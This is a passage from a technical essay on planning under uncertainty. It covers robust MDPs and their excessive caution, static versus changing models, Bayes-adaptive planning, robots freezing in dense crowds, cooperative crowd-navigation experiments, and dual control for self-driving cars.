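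value of a = r(s, a) + γ × min over odds p in the set of [sum over next states s′ of p(s′) × V(s′)]

where r(s, a) is the immediate payoff of action a in state s and γ is the discount factor. It then picks the action with the highest value. The minimum represents an adversary that replies to each action with the most harmful odds available.

Work of this kind goes back at least to 1973. In 2005, Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui distinguished an adversary that must keep to one choice from one that may change its choice at every step, according to the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024).

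The formula takes a separate minimum at every state, so the adversary may combine the worst odds for one state with the worst odds for another. This is valid if the set is rectangular, meaning that the odds at one state don't restrict the odds at any other. Some results need a stronger version, in which the odds are also separate for each action at the same state. The name comes from geometry, where a point in a rectangle can have any horizontal position in its range, whatever its vertical position.

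Unknown driver types break this assumption, because a driver's type affects his behaviour in many places. Suppose the driver ahead is either impatient or slow. An impatient driver pushes in at the bridge, which loses the planner 5 points, and then speeds off. A slow driver lets the planner cross first but holds it up later in the village, which also loses it 5 points. Either way, the planner loses only 5 points. But a planner with a rectangular set assumes that the driver may be impatient at the bridge and slow in the village, so it prepares to lose 10 points and will accept a detour that loses 7.

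Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, identify this as the main source of excessive caution in robust MDPs. They note that with separate sets, the planner prepares for every parameter to take its worst value at the same time, which rarely happens. The order of moves also affects what the planner can guarantee. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, two actions at one state depend on the same unknown number. The planner can guarantee 55 points if the adversary sees the action before setting the number, and 75 if the adversary has to set the number first.

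Worst-case planning is also cautious because it ignores probabilities. Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* that evidence which makes some models more likely and others less likely, without ruling any out, does not change the worst case. At the junction, edging forward and then acting on what it sees earns the planner 9 points if the driver gives way and 1 if he refuses, while the detour earns 2 in both cases. The worst-case planner therefore takes the detour. It would not give up any points for a perfect look, because in the worst case the look shows that the driver will refuse and the planner takes the detour anyway.

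### When a changing model does no more harm than a fixed one

An adversary that may change the odds at every step has at least as many options as one that must choose once, so it can do at least as much harm, and sometimes much more. The course notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) give an example. An agent moves between two rooms and earns a point for each step that leaves it in the same room. The adversary controls only the probability that the agent's next room is the left one, which must be the same for both rooms. If the adversary can change this probability at every step, it sends the agent left and right alternately, and the agent never earns anything. If the adversary has to fix the probability, the best it can do is set it near one half, and the agent still expects about 5 points at a discount factor of 0.9.

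If the set is rectangular, the adversary may choose different odds for each room. It can then fix the rule "from the left room go right, and from the right room go left". Even though this rule never changes, the agent earns nothing, just as it did when the odds could vary over time.

This is why the static and dynamic values often coincide. Iyengar proved it for sets that are rectangular by state and action, with planner and adversary both limited to memoryless policies, which choose according to the current state alone. Grand-Clément's notes give a fuller account for sets that include their own boundaries:

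- If the planner's policy is memoryless and the set is rectangular by state, the worst fixed model is as harmful as the worst sequence of changing ones.
- If the planner may use memory, the best value it can guarantee is still the same in both cases, provided that the set is rectangular by state and action, or is rectangular by state and also convex. A convex set has no gaps, so it contains every mixture of the models in it.

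Without these conditions the two values can differ. In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) prove that the values can also differ in robust POMDPs, where the planner cannot see the whole state. Their example is a delivery drone that may drift off course. A dented blade causes drift with an unknown but fixed probability, whereas wind causes drift with a probability that keeps changing. They also allow for intermediate cases, where the adversary has to commit to some of the probabilities only after a certain point. They found that earlier algorithms for robust POMDPs had made different, unstated assumptions about when the probabilities are fixed, and so had computed optimal plans for different problems.

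### What a planner gains from memory

The condition about gaps determines whether the planner can learn anything. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, a planner comes repeatedly to a fork with two roads. One road earns a point and the other earns nothing, and either way the planner is back at the fork two steps later. In one of the two possible models, the left road always earns the point, and in the other, the right road always does.

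A memoryless planner's best strategy is to toss a coin at every visit to choose a road, which guarantees about 2.37 points at a discount of 0.9. A planner with memory can guarantee about 4.29 by tossing a coin only on the first visit, then keeping to that road if it earns a point and switching for good if it earns nothing. If an adversary can swap the roads at every visit, memory gives no advantage, and the guarantee is again about 2.37.

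Suppose the adversary must still fix the model, but the left road can now lead to the point with any probability p from 0 to 1, and the right road with probability 1 − p. The set of possible models then has no gaps, and the guarantee is 2.37 even for a planner with memory, because the adversary can fix p at one half, which makes the roads identical and leaves the planner nothing to learn.

A planner with memory can do better than one that tosses a coin every time. If it tries one road and then keeps to it or switches as before, its success rate from the second visit onwards is p² + (1 − p)². This is one half when p is one half, and higher for every other value. At p = 0.8 it is 68%. The plan with memory therefore has the same guarantee as the coin and does better in every case except the worst. The theorems about static and dynamic values compare guarantees, so they do not rule out a benefit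 from learning about a fixed model. However, a planner that maximises only its guarantee has no reason to prefer the plan with memory.

Fixed models are common in practice. In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024) give the example of a controller that has to stabilise aircraft of different shapes and masses. An aircraft's shape does not change from one second to the next. Yet they observe that the first algorithms for robust MDPs, and most of the recent ones, assume that the model can change at every step.

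### Why planners assume that the model changes

The main reason is that the calculation is much easier. Planners usually solve MDPs by dynamic programming, which stores one value for each state and computes it from the values of the states that may come next. This works only if a state is worth the same on every visit, which is not true in the two-state example with a fixed X. At a discount of 0.5, which Benyamine and colleagues use, the first state is worth 1.386 points at the start. Putting that number back into the formula gives 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.386, or 1.347, instead of 1.386. The two differ because an agent that is still in the first state after one step has learned that X is probably high, so the state is then worth about 1.55.

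If X is redrawn at random at every step, the agent learns nothing from staying, so the state keeps its value and the equation holds. In larger problems, where there are several possible models and the planner wants the best average payoff, dynamic programming also solves the resampled version efficiently. The static version is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. According to Grand-Clément, it is NP-hard even with only two equally likely models and a limited number of steps.

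Worst-case planning with a fixed model is just as hard if the set is not rectangular. Even finding the worst case for a single given plan can be NP-hard, as Grand-Clément shows by adapting a proof by Goh and colleagues. In the proof, a traveller moves between towns and earns a point on each visit home. The adversary fixes the odds of taking each road. The odds of the roads out of each town must add up to 1, and so must the odds of the roads into it, which links the choices at different towns. The adversary wants to keep the traveller away from home for as long as possible, and no choice does this better than a tour that visits every other town exactly once before returning. Computing the worst case would therefore reveal whether such a tour exists, which is an NP-hard problem. With a rectangular set, the adversary could choose the odds of the roads out of each town separately, and this difficulty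 would disappear.

A theorem by Benyamine and colleagues shows that dynamic programming can handle few ways of scoring a plan when the odds are unknown. Their planner calculates a plan's average payoff under each possible model, then combines these averages into one score that expresses its attitude to risk, such as their mean, their minimum or the mean of the worst tenth. The theorem covers every score that depends only on how the averages are distributed and never falls when all of them rise. It identifies which of these scores dynamic programming can handle in every problem where the odds at different states are independent and the range of possible odds has no gaps.

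| | Scores that dynamic programming can handle |
|---|---|
| Static model | The minimum or the maximum |
| Resampled model | The minimum, the maximum or the mean |

The two-state example fits this result. At a discount of 0.9, the lowest possible value is 1 point and the highest is 10 whether X is fixed or redrawn, and only the mean differs between the two cases.

In part of their proof, Benyamine and colleagues show that a score compatible with dynamic programming must double when all payoffs double, and that the score of a sum of independent payoffs must equal the sum of their scores. The average of many independent copies of a payoff therefore has the same score as a single copy. By the law of large numbers, that average converges to the mean, so a score that changes smoothly with the distribution must equal the mean. This argument doesn't apply to the minimum and maximum, because a tiny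 chance of an extreme result can change them a lot. With a static model the mean fails too, as the two-state example shows, so no smooth score works.

This helps explain why worst-case planning became so common for fixed models. Of the cautious attitudes the theorem covers, it is the only one that lets the planner keep one number per state. Several popular alternatives do not, including the mean of the worst tenth and the payoff that a plan exceeds under 90% of models. The theorem restricts only the method of calculation, so a planner can still reasonably use these alternatives if it stores more than one number per state or gives up dynamic programming.

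### Adding the belief to the state

The most direct remedy is to make the belief part of the state, as the full belief planner did at the junction. A Bayes-adaptive MDP, which is a POMDP whose hidden part never changes, does this for unknown odds. Sharma and colleagues credit the formulation to Duff's 2002 thesis. In the queue, the belief depends only on how many steps the driver has waited, so adding that count to the state is enough for dynamic programming to work again and find the plan of waiting one step and then leaving. Larger problems usually need approximations, such as simulating possible futures.

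A Bayes-adaptive planner relies on its initial belief, which may be badly wrong. Worst-case planning avoids that risk but tends to be too cautious. Researchers have tried several compromises over the past fifteen years.

In 2012, Mannor and colleagues limited how many times an adversary may depart from the planner's normal model to one of a set of worse models. If the limit is zero, the planner ignores the danger, and if the adversary may depart at every step, the result is ordinary worst-case planning. When the planner can see each departure after it happens, it adds the number still allowed to the state and solves the problem by dynamic programming. When the adversary has to choose in advance which states will be abnormal, and the planner never finds out, the problem is NP-hard again, unless only the payoffs are uncertain.

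They tested the version with visible departures on a simulated shop that holds up to 20 items, buys them for 5 and sells them for 50. About ten customers come on a normal day, with rare rushes of 20. Over 100,000 runs of 100 days, a planner that allowed for roughly the expected number of rushes did about as well as the best policy for a shopkeeper who knew about them. Planners that allowed for no rushes, or for one every day, did worse.

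If each day has an independent 5% chance of a rush, the formula for choosing the limit gives 11 rushes in 100 days. There is at least a 95% chance that the number of rushes will stay within that limit, so the planner need not prepare for 100. The experiment shows that a limit reduces needless caution, but it does not test learning, because the rushes came at random and the planner had nothing fixed to learn.

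Sharma and colleagues combined caution with learning in 2019. Their planner is Bayes-adaptive, but an adversary may distort its initial belief before planning begins. The adversary can multiply the probability of any model by up to 1/α, where α is between 0 and 1, taking the difference from the other models. At α = 1 it can change nothing. The planner in effect maximises its average payoff over the worst fraction α of models.

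At the junction, α = 0.8 would let the adversary raise the probability that the driver never gives way from 40% to 50%. Edging forward would then be worth 5 points, still well above the detour's 2. The planner would choose the detour only if α were below about 0.46.

Their larger experiment simulates a patient whose health starts at 3 on a scale from 0 (death) to 19. There are three treatments, and the patient may respond to them in 15 ways. The planner gives the first of these a probability of 25% and each of the others about 5.4%, and it plans four steps ahead. A treatment that helps under one response may harm under another, so the planner needs to identify the response quickly.

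With α = 1, the planner did best when its initial belief was right, but its results could worsen rapidly as the true probabilities moved away from that belief. With α = 0.2, its results depended much less on the belief but were worse when the belief was right. With α = 0.6, it kept most of the performance it had with α = 1 and gained some protection against a wrong belief. The planner also did better than a common shortcut, which changes the payoffs to penalise risk and then plans as usual. That shortcut lowered the average result whatever the true probabilities of the responses were.

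This method ignores the risk of bad luck because it averages over chance outcomes before it considers the worst models. It assigns no risk to staking 100 points on the toss of a coin known to be fair, since the average result is zero under every model. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies the same kind of caution to the total payoff instead. Its planner guards against both bad luck and an unfavourable model, and can still learn which model it faces. It finds approximate solutions by treating the problem as a game against an adversary and searching simulated futures.

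Since then, Zouitine and colleagues have returned to planning for the worst case among fixed models. Their algorithm finds the best plan for one model, searches for the model in which that plan does worst, adds that model to a list, and plans again for the whole list. In tests on standard control problems, it was competitive with the leading methods that assume a changing model. However, they consider only memoryless policies, because the static and dynamic values coincide for these. Their method assumes that the model is fixed but does not try to identify it.

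### Agents trained on too few examples

A learning program can face a hidden fixed model even when it sees the whole state. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh et al., 2021) shows this with a guessing task. An agent has to name what a picture shows. If it guesses wrongly, it loses a point and has to guess again for the same picture. The agent can learn the right answer for every training picture, so it never needs a second guess in training. With a new picture, its limited training leaves it unsure of the right answer, which stays the same for the whole task.

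Suppose a well-calibrated agent sees a new picture, gives a probability of 50% to a shirt, 30% to a coat and 20% to a dress, and may guess up to 20 times. An agent that treats the label as redrawn at random before every guess says "shirt" every time, and expects to make one mistake on average before it succeeds. But the label never changes, so half the time the agent is wrong on all 20 guesses, and it makes 10 mistakes on average.

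An agent that rules out each failed guess says "shirt", then "coat", then "dress", and averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7 mistakes. An agent with no memory cannot rule anything out, so it should at least vary its guesses at random. With the best mix of guesses it averages about 1.9 mistakes, far fewer than if it always said "shirt".

All three agents start with the same 50% forecast for "shirt". More training on the same pictures would not teach any of them to rule out failed guesses, because the first guess is already right in training. Ghosh and colleagues call the problem an epistemic POMDP, because the agent does not know the true rules, which makes them a hidden part of a task that otherwise has nothing hidden. To solve it approximately, they train several linked policies on different samples of the training tasks and use the disagreement among them to represent what the agent does not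 know. On Procgen, a collection of video games with computer-generated levels, this improved performance on levels the agent had not seen.

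## Robots that stop moving in crowds

Where pedestrians walk depends partly on what a nearby robot does, whereas the picture's label in the guessing task stays the same whatever the agent guesses. Many robots are not designed to account for this. They predict where each person will go, then look for a path around the predictions, and in a crowd they often find none. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the freezing robot problem. Once the scene reaches a certain complexity, the planner judges every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, even though a usable path typically exists.

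### How one pedestrian can block a corridor

A common way to predict a pedestrian is the Kalman filter, which tracks a moving object's position and speed along with the uncertainty about both. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gives the rule by which this uncertainty grows at each step of prediction:

next Σ = A Σ Aᵀ + F W Fᵀ

Σ is a covariance matrix that describes the uncertainty about a person's position and speed. A is the model of how people move, W is the size of their random accelerations, and F converts those accelerations into changes of position and speed. The first term carries forward the planner's existing uncertainty, and the second adds uncertainty from new random accelerations. New observations would shrink Σ, but a planner predicting several seconds ahead doesn't have them yet.

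In an invented example, a person walks towards a robot along the middle of a corridor 3 m wide. If the robot keeps close to one wall, its centre is 1.2 m from the middle line and must stay at least 0.6 m from the person's. The path is therefore safe unless the person drifts more than 0.6 m towards that wall before they meet. The planner gives the person's sideways speed a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 m per second. It can treat this speed as fixed but unknown, or as redrawn every second.

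| Seconds until they meet | Spread if speed is fixed | Chance of conflict | Spread if speed is redrawn | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 m | 0.1% | 0.20 m | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.40 m | 6.7% | 0.28 m | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.60 m | 16% | 0.35 m | 4.2% |
| 4 | 0.80 m | 23% | 0.40 m | 6.7% |

If the robot accepts at most a 1% chance of conflict, it rejects this path whenever it would meet the person two or more seconds from now. A path along the other wall is just as risky and one down the middle is riskier, so a single person leaves the robot with no acceptable path through the corridor.

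Treating ignorance as noise makes the forecast narrower here, because independent drifts partly cancel out. The error is in the planner's prediction of what it will learn. If the person's sideways speed is fixed, one second of watching will reveal it, and at least one wall will then be clear because the person cannot drift towards both. A planner that accounts for this can set off at once and choose a wall later. If the speed is redrawn every second, a second of watching shows where the person is now but not where they will drift next, so the robot will probably still find both walls too risky.

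A robot that stops for a single pedestrian can soon move again, because its forecast of the person's path becomes more certain as the person approaches. In a steady stream of people, someone else is always a few seconds away, and that person's path is still uncertain, so the robot stays stopped.

### Why better forecasts are not enough

Trautman and Krause argue that freezing has little to do with the forecasts for individual pedestrians or the uncertainty in those forecasts. If they are right, the corridor example suggests the wrong explanation, that robots freeze because they treat ignorance as noise and so don't count on learning more. Some engineers have acted on a similar explanation. Trautman describes a planner by Du Toit and Burdick that anticipates future observations and keeps the uncertainty about each person at the level of measurement error instead of letting it grow. Other researchers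 built more accurate models of individual pedestrians. But Trautman and Krause report an experiment in which a robot that limited the uncertainty was still highly overcautious.

Their argument asks what a perfect forecast would achieve. Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, present it as a lower bound:

expected cost of the best plan ≥ E over z of [min over robot paths f of J(f | z)]

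Here z is a complete record of where everyone will walk, and J is the cost of the robot's path, including its length and penalties for collisions. The right-hand side is the average cost for a robot that has the whole record before it chooses a path. No planner with less information can achieve a lower average cost, for the same reason that free information could not hurt at the junction. If every path has too high a cost even for this robot, more precise predictions will not get robots with less information moving.

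Suppose three friends now walk abreast down the corridor, one along the middle and the others 0.8 m to either side, and the robot knows exactly where their present course will take them. The robot needs 0.6 m of clearance, but it would pass only 0.4 m from the nearest friend whether it kept to the wall or went between two of them. It therefore has no path, even though it is certain of their course. In practice, the friends would see the robot coming and one of them would move over.

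Trautman also proves that if people keep to their paths and more of them enter a fixed area, the robot's lowest possible cost rises without limit. The proof doesn't give the density at which this starts to matter. It applies only if nobody reacts to the robot, but the planners make the same assumption.

A robot may freeze because of three separate problems. The first is epistemic uncertainty about where people are going, which a few seconds of observation can reduce. The second is aleatory uncertainty, because people wander and change pace unpredictably. No available observation removes this uncertainty, so the robot has to leave a margin for it. The third is misspecification. The planner doesn't model how people respond to the robot, so none of the types of person it considers ever makes room. Ordinary observation may not correct this error, because a robot that keeps well away from people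 gives them no reason to step aside and so collects no evidence that they would.

### Predicting people and robot together

One remedy is to predict how people would react to each path the robot might take. Trautman and Patel reject the crude version, in which everybody gives way, because a robot that relied on it would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous. Trautman and Krause instead treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and predict everyone jointly:

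P(robot's path, people's paths | observations) = (1/Z) × ψ × product of the separate forecasts

Each separate forecast is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole smooth paths, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor ψ links the paths. For every pair of agents and every moment, it includes the term

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two agents, h sets the safety margin and α the strength of the effect. With α at 0.99, a moment at which two agents occupy the same spot multiplies the probability of that joint future by 0.01. At distance h the multiplier is 0.40, and at 2h it is 0.87. Futures in which people and robot all shift a little therefore become more probable than futures in which they collide. In the corridor, it is enough for one of the outer friends to move 20 cm inwards.

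The planner finds the most probable joint future, and the robot takes the first step of its own part. The planner then repeats the calculation with new observations, so it learns passively. If somebody isn't making room, the evidence of this grows as the robot approaches and eventually outweighs the expectation of cooperation, so the robot goes round. Like the planner at the junction that acted on the most likely type, this planner ignores how bad the less probable futures would be. Frequent replanning reduces the danger for a slow robot.

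Trautman first tried the method on a recording of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In ten scenes, each planner received the start and destination of a real person crossing the crowd. Planning without cooperation gave paths about 6% longer than the person's on average, and planning with it gave paths about 2% shorter. However, the recorded crowd had made room for a human walker and could not react to a robot.

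### A university cafeteria at lunchtime

*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2015) describes the live test, which comprised 488 runs in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. The robot had to travel 6 m between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, through unscripted crowds of up to about one person per square metre, or roughly shoulder to shoulder. Its top speed was 0.3 m per second, so a run took at least 20 seconds. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, and the planner considered the five most likely to collide with the robot. Diners in denser crowds hardly noticed an early version of the robot, so the team gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

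According to *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, an earlier account of the same trial by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, a run counted as unsafe if an operator stopped the robot. The operator did so when the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. Three of the planners differed in whether they predicted that people would make room and whether they allowed for several possible destinations, such as the different food counters.

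| Planner | People make room | Several destinations | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, same mix of crowds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | No | Yes | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Simple cooperative | Yes | No | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Full cooperative | Yes | Yes | 108 | 19% | 32% |

Trautman and colleagues conclude that the noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the full cooperative one. This overstates the full cooperative planner's advantage, because the noncooperative planner happened to run in denser crowds (last column), and all three planners did worse as density rose. If we apply each planner's published rate of unsafe runs at each density to the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds, the ratio falls from about 3.3 to 2, and the same ratio for the simple cooperative planner falls from about 2.25 to 1.5. These corrected figures are rough because some of the rates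 rest on only a handful of runs, but the cooperative planners are still clearly safer.

The comparison also helps separate the causes of freezing. Removing the model of several destinations from the full cooperative planner raises its corrected rate from 32% to 42%, while removing the model of people's response raises it to 63%. The noncooperative planner planned around only the most probable path of each person, so spreading uncertainty cannot explain its failures. It treated the middle of the room as impassable and moved the robot slowly along the walls, where the robot's movements were not precise enough to avoid a collision. The cooperative robot entered the crowd more readily, and people then made room for it.

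A simpler, reactive planner could only drive straight ahead, and at each step it chose the highest speed that looked safe over the next half-second. It was always safe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it did stop and wait for the crowd to thin. A forecast spreads little in half a second, so an explosion of uncertainty didn't cause this robot to stop either.

At most densities, the full cooperative planner's completed runs were nearly as fast as those of human operators steering the same robot. The noncooperative planner's completed runs were also fairly fast, but they were mostly runs in which the crowd happened to leave a gap. Nobody had to stop the robot when a human was steering it, whereas all three planners in the table regularly failed above 0.8 people per square metre. The earlier account puts the cooperative planner on a level with human operators in crowds near one person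 per square metre, and the 2015 article lowers this to 0.8, but both compare speed rather than safety.

Trautman, who had designed the planners, was the safety operator on every run. He walked within a few metres of the robot, which may have influenced the crowd, and decided when a collision was imminent. The team tried to keep conditions identical, but the outcome still depended on his judgement.

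Expecting people to cooperate may not be enough for a robot to navigate well. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) reports that robots also navigate badly in sparse crowds, with one earlier test showing a threefold loss of performance between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre. The paper attributes this to misjudging how willing people are to make room, particularly by assuming that this willingness stays constant. In its example, a person and a robot meet at a doorway wide enough for both to pass at once. A robot that ignores the person's response dodges needlessly. One that predicts a response, but assumes the person will be as flexible at the door as in open space, expects them to rush through the gap and plans to rush as well. When the planner lets both sides' flexibility change on the way, they pass smoothly. This is a single simulated example, but it identifies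 a difficulty for any planner that represents willingness to make room as a fixed type.

### Widening the forecast on purpose

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) takes almost the opposite approach. When a person behaves in a way the robot's model cannot explain, the robot treats the behaviour as noise and widens its forecast, without looking for the reason.

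They start from a common model of human choice, the noisily rational or Boltzmann model, in which people usually choose good actions and sometimes choose worse ones:

P(u | x; β, θ) = exp(β Q(x, u; θ)) / sum over all actions u′ of exp(β Q(x, u′; θ))

Q measures how good action u is from position x for a person with goal θ, such as a destination. For a walker, Q is minus the total distance to the destination if the next step is u. β sets how strongly Q affects the probability of an action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and when β is large the person almost always takes the best one.

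Researchers usually interpret β as how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues interpret it as how well the robot's model predicts the person's behavior, and call it model confidence. A walker who swerves may have a good reason that the robot cannot detect. In confidence-aware prediction, the robot therefore keeps a probability distribution over about ten values of β and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observed step.

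Suppose a walker's total distance is 5 m if they go straight on and 5.3 m if they veer left or right. With β = 10, the model predicts a 91% chance of going straight. With β = 0.05, each of the three options has a probability of about a third. A robot that starts with equal belief in the two values assigns a 62% probability to "straight on". If the walker veers left, the probability of β = 10 falls from 50% to 12%, and the robot assigns only 41% to "straight on" for a similar choice at the next step. After a second veer, the probability of β = 10 is about 2%.

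The low value of β thus works as a catch-all type. A planner using Bayes' rule cannot discover an aim that is missing from its list, but it can shift belief towards the hypothesis that none of the listed aims explains much. Between observations, Fisac and colleagues also let the belief drift back towards equal probabilities, so that older evidence counts for less. This is a middle course between treating β as fixed and redrawing it at every step, and it lets the robot regain confidence when the person becomes predictable again.

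They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, which had to cross the same room while keeping its estimated chance of collision at or below 1%. One version inferred the confidence β, and the other two fixed it at 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a destination the robot knew, the three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill the robot did not know about, the version that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed versions came closer to the person and took longer to arrive. When people went on to a destination missing from the robot's list, all three versions kept similar distances, but the one that inferred β was several seconds faster.

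A planner has to estimate the total risk of a collision along a path. If a person has a 1% chance of being in the way at each of ten moments, and the planner treats the moments as independent, the total risk is nearly 10%. But someone who is out of the way now will probably still be out of the way a moment later, so a planner that assumes independence will reject paths that are reasonably safe. Fisac and colleagues consider independence unrealistic and too cautious, so they use the highest risk at any single moment, here 1%. This tends to underestimate the risk, and they rely on constant replanning to correct it.

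The experiments involved one walker at a time in a small room, and the model assumes that the person does not react to the robot. That assumption suits a small drone that has to keep out of people's way, but it could cause problems in a crowd. A person who steps aside for the robot leaves the direct route, just like the walker who veered left. The step doesn't fit the model, so the robot's confidence in the model falls, the forecast widens and the robot becomes more cautious when it should have moved into the space. Fisac and colleagues leave models of mutual reaction and groups of people to future work. Their method protects a robot when people move for reasons it doesn't know about, but it doesn't solve freezing when people are moving because of the robot. More recent work, such as *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*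 (2026), aims to make such predictions faster.

### Freezing in current systems

Freezing remains a problem, and robots that avoid it often collide more. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, simulated a robot in a 3 m by 3 m arena with up to 21 pedestrians, or 2.33 per square metre, which is more than twice the density of the fullest cafeteria crowds. ORCA, a widely used geometric method, kept the robot safe but often left it in deadlock. Several planners trained by reinforcement learning had the reverse problem and collided much more often.

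Zhang and colleagues trained a planner with 11 to 16 pedestrians. In tests with up to 21, it reached its destination in more than 99% of runs and did so without a collision in 86%, over 60 percentage points better than the other learned planners. It also froze much less than the geometric methods. One of their changes was to reduce the penalty for coming close to people as the crowd thickens, so that penalties don't accumulate just because more people are nearby. Still, about one run in seven included a collision or failed to reach the destination, which would be far too many among real people.

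ORCA's deadlocks are hard to explain with the simplest version of Trautman and Krause's diagnosis, that robots freeze when they don't model how people make room. *TASC* (2026), which presents another crowd planner, repeats this diagnosis but also notes that ORCA assumes each agent takes half of the responsibility for avoiding a collision. A robot that expects cooperation can still freeze, because in a tight crowd there may be no velocity that satisfies all of ORCA's constraints at once. As Sun and colleagues suggest, it seems to matter how much room the planner expects people to make, and when.

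Another approach, used in *HiCrowd* (2026), is to have the robot follow pedestrians who are already going its way. The robot froze less often with this method than with any other tested, on every dataset. In some of these tests, the pedestrians replayed recorded paths and could not react, and there the learned planners collided more and ORCA took longer. Such replays disadvantage planners that rely on people to make room. Trautman and Patel suggest using simulations to rule planners out, since a good result does not show that a planner will work among real people.

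Evidence from real streets is more encouraging but comes from thinner crowds. *Deploying SICNav in the Field* (2025) reports that a robot with an interactive planner drove itself 6.73 km in nearly 1 hour 51 minutes. People had to take control about once every nine minutes indoors, once every three minutes on a campus and once every 80 seconds on pavements, where the robot could not detect downward steps. On average it detected between 2.5 and just over 3 people at a time, whereas the Caltech cafeteria held between 5 and 30 at lunchtime. The robot rarely met people blocking every path, so the deployment is a weak test of whether it would freeze.

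## Cars that test what another driver will do

A car that edges into a junction to see whether another driver slows down is moving partly to learn, whereas a robot in a crowd learns about people as a by-product of moving among them. Control engineers call the car's approach dual control, because one action both steers a system and changes what the controller knows about it. The name comes from a 1960 article by A. A. Feldbaum. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, take their formal definition from that article and later work, including a 1974 paper by Bar-Shalom and Tse.

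An action has a dual effect if it has some chance of changing the spread of the planner's belief about a hidden quantity. Variance or a higher moment measures the spread if the quantity lies on a scale, such as how attentive a driver is, and entropy measures it if the quantity is one of a list of types. At the junction, edging forward has a dual effect because it reduces the entropy of the planner's 60% belief from 0.97 bits to zero. Hanging back leaves the belief at 60%, so it has no dual effect.

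A planner can meet the definition without foreseeing this effect or benefiting from it. A passive learner that draws level with another car for some other reason may also provoke a reaction and learn from it. Hu and Fisac prove that their planner has the dual effect, but they show only that the car's actions can change the belief, which would also be true of a passive learner in the same car. It is more useful to distinguish planners by whether they take this effect into account when choosing an action.

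Uncertainty can change a good plan by adding caution or probing, both of which give something up now. Caution limits the harm that ignorance could cause, as when a car leaves a wider gap or takes a detour, while probing reduces the ignorance. The two conflict near another car, because probing usually requires moving closer and caution requires staying back.

*Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) explains that the problem arises on roads because a car's sensors can measure many of the relevant physical variables accurately, but the car can only infer a driver's intentions and aggressiveness from behaviour. When all types of driver are behaving alike, the car cannot tell which type it is facing unless it does something that would make them respond differently.

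### A reward for information

The simpler way to make a car probe is to add a reward for information to its objective, which engineers call explicit dual control:

score of a plan = expected performance + λ × [H(b) − H(b′)]

H(b) is the entropy of the current belief, and H(b′) is the entropy of the belief after the next observation. The weight λ sets how much performance the car gives up for a given reduction in entropy.

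Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, had a car plan actions to learn about a human driver's style, such as nudging into their lane. In simulation and in a user study, this estimated people's hidden states significantly better than passive observation. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), an overview of related work, describes cars that inch forward at a junction to find out whether another driver will let them through. The planner had no hand-written rules for these manoeuvres. It worked directly with the car's controls, and inching forward emerged because it scored well.

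Hu and Fisac object that the reward is hard to design, its weight is hard to tune, and performance can be inconsistent as a result. The junction example shows one reason. Suppose the planner receives the reward but otherwise treats its belief as frozen. If it puts the chance that the driver will give way at 90%, going is worth 7 points and edging forward is worth 6 plus the reward. If it puts the chance at 10%, the detour is worth 2 and edging forward is worth 1 plus the reward. The entropy is 0.47 bits in both cases, so the planner edges forward in both if λ is above 2.13 and in neither if it is below.

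But the right choices differ. Edging forward is actually worth 8.2 at 90%, more than going, and 1.8 at 10%, less than the detour. No value of λ gives the right choice in both cases because, as Laouar and colleagues object, entropy is calculated without regard to the decision.

### Probing without a reward

Implicit dual control includes the future belief in the plan, as the full belief planner did at the junction, so it needs no separate reward. An exact calculation is far too slow for a moving car, so Hu and Fisac approximate it.

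In their main example, a self-driving car wants to overtake a human driver on a highway. The driver's behaviour is a blend of two habits. A focused driver makes room when the car tries to merge in front, and a distracted one does not. The driver also prefers either the left lane or the right. The car knows neither the blend nor the preferred lane, and it predicts the driver's actions with the same noisily rational model that Fisac and colleagues used for pedestrians. Its planner then builds a scenario tree:

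1. It draws a few samples of the hidden quantities from its current belief, and each sample starts a branch.
2. On each branch, it predicts how the driver would respond to the car's planned action. It approximates the possible responses with a bell curve centred on the driver's best one, which gives a simple formula for the belief the car would hold after seeing the response.
3. It branches again from that new belief, for a small number of steps.
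4. It then extends each branch without splitting it further. In these later steps the car uses what it has learned but learns nothing more.
5. The car carries out the first action, observes the driver and builds a new tree.

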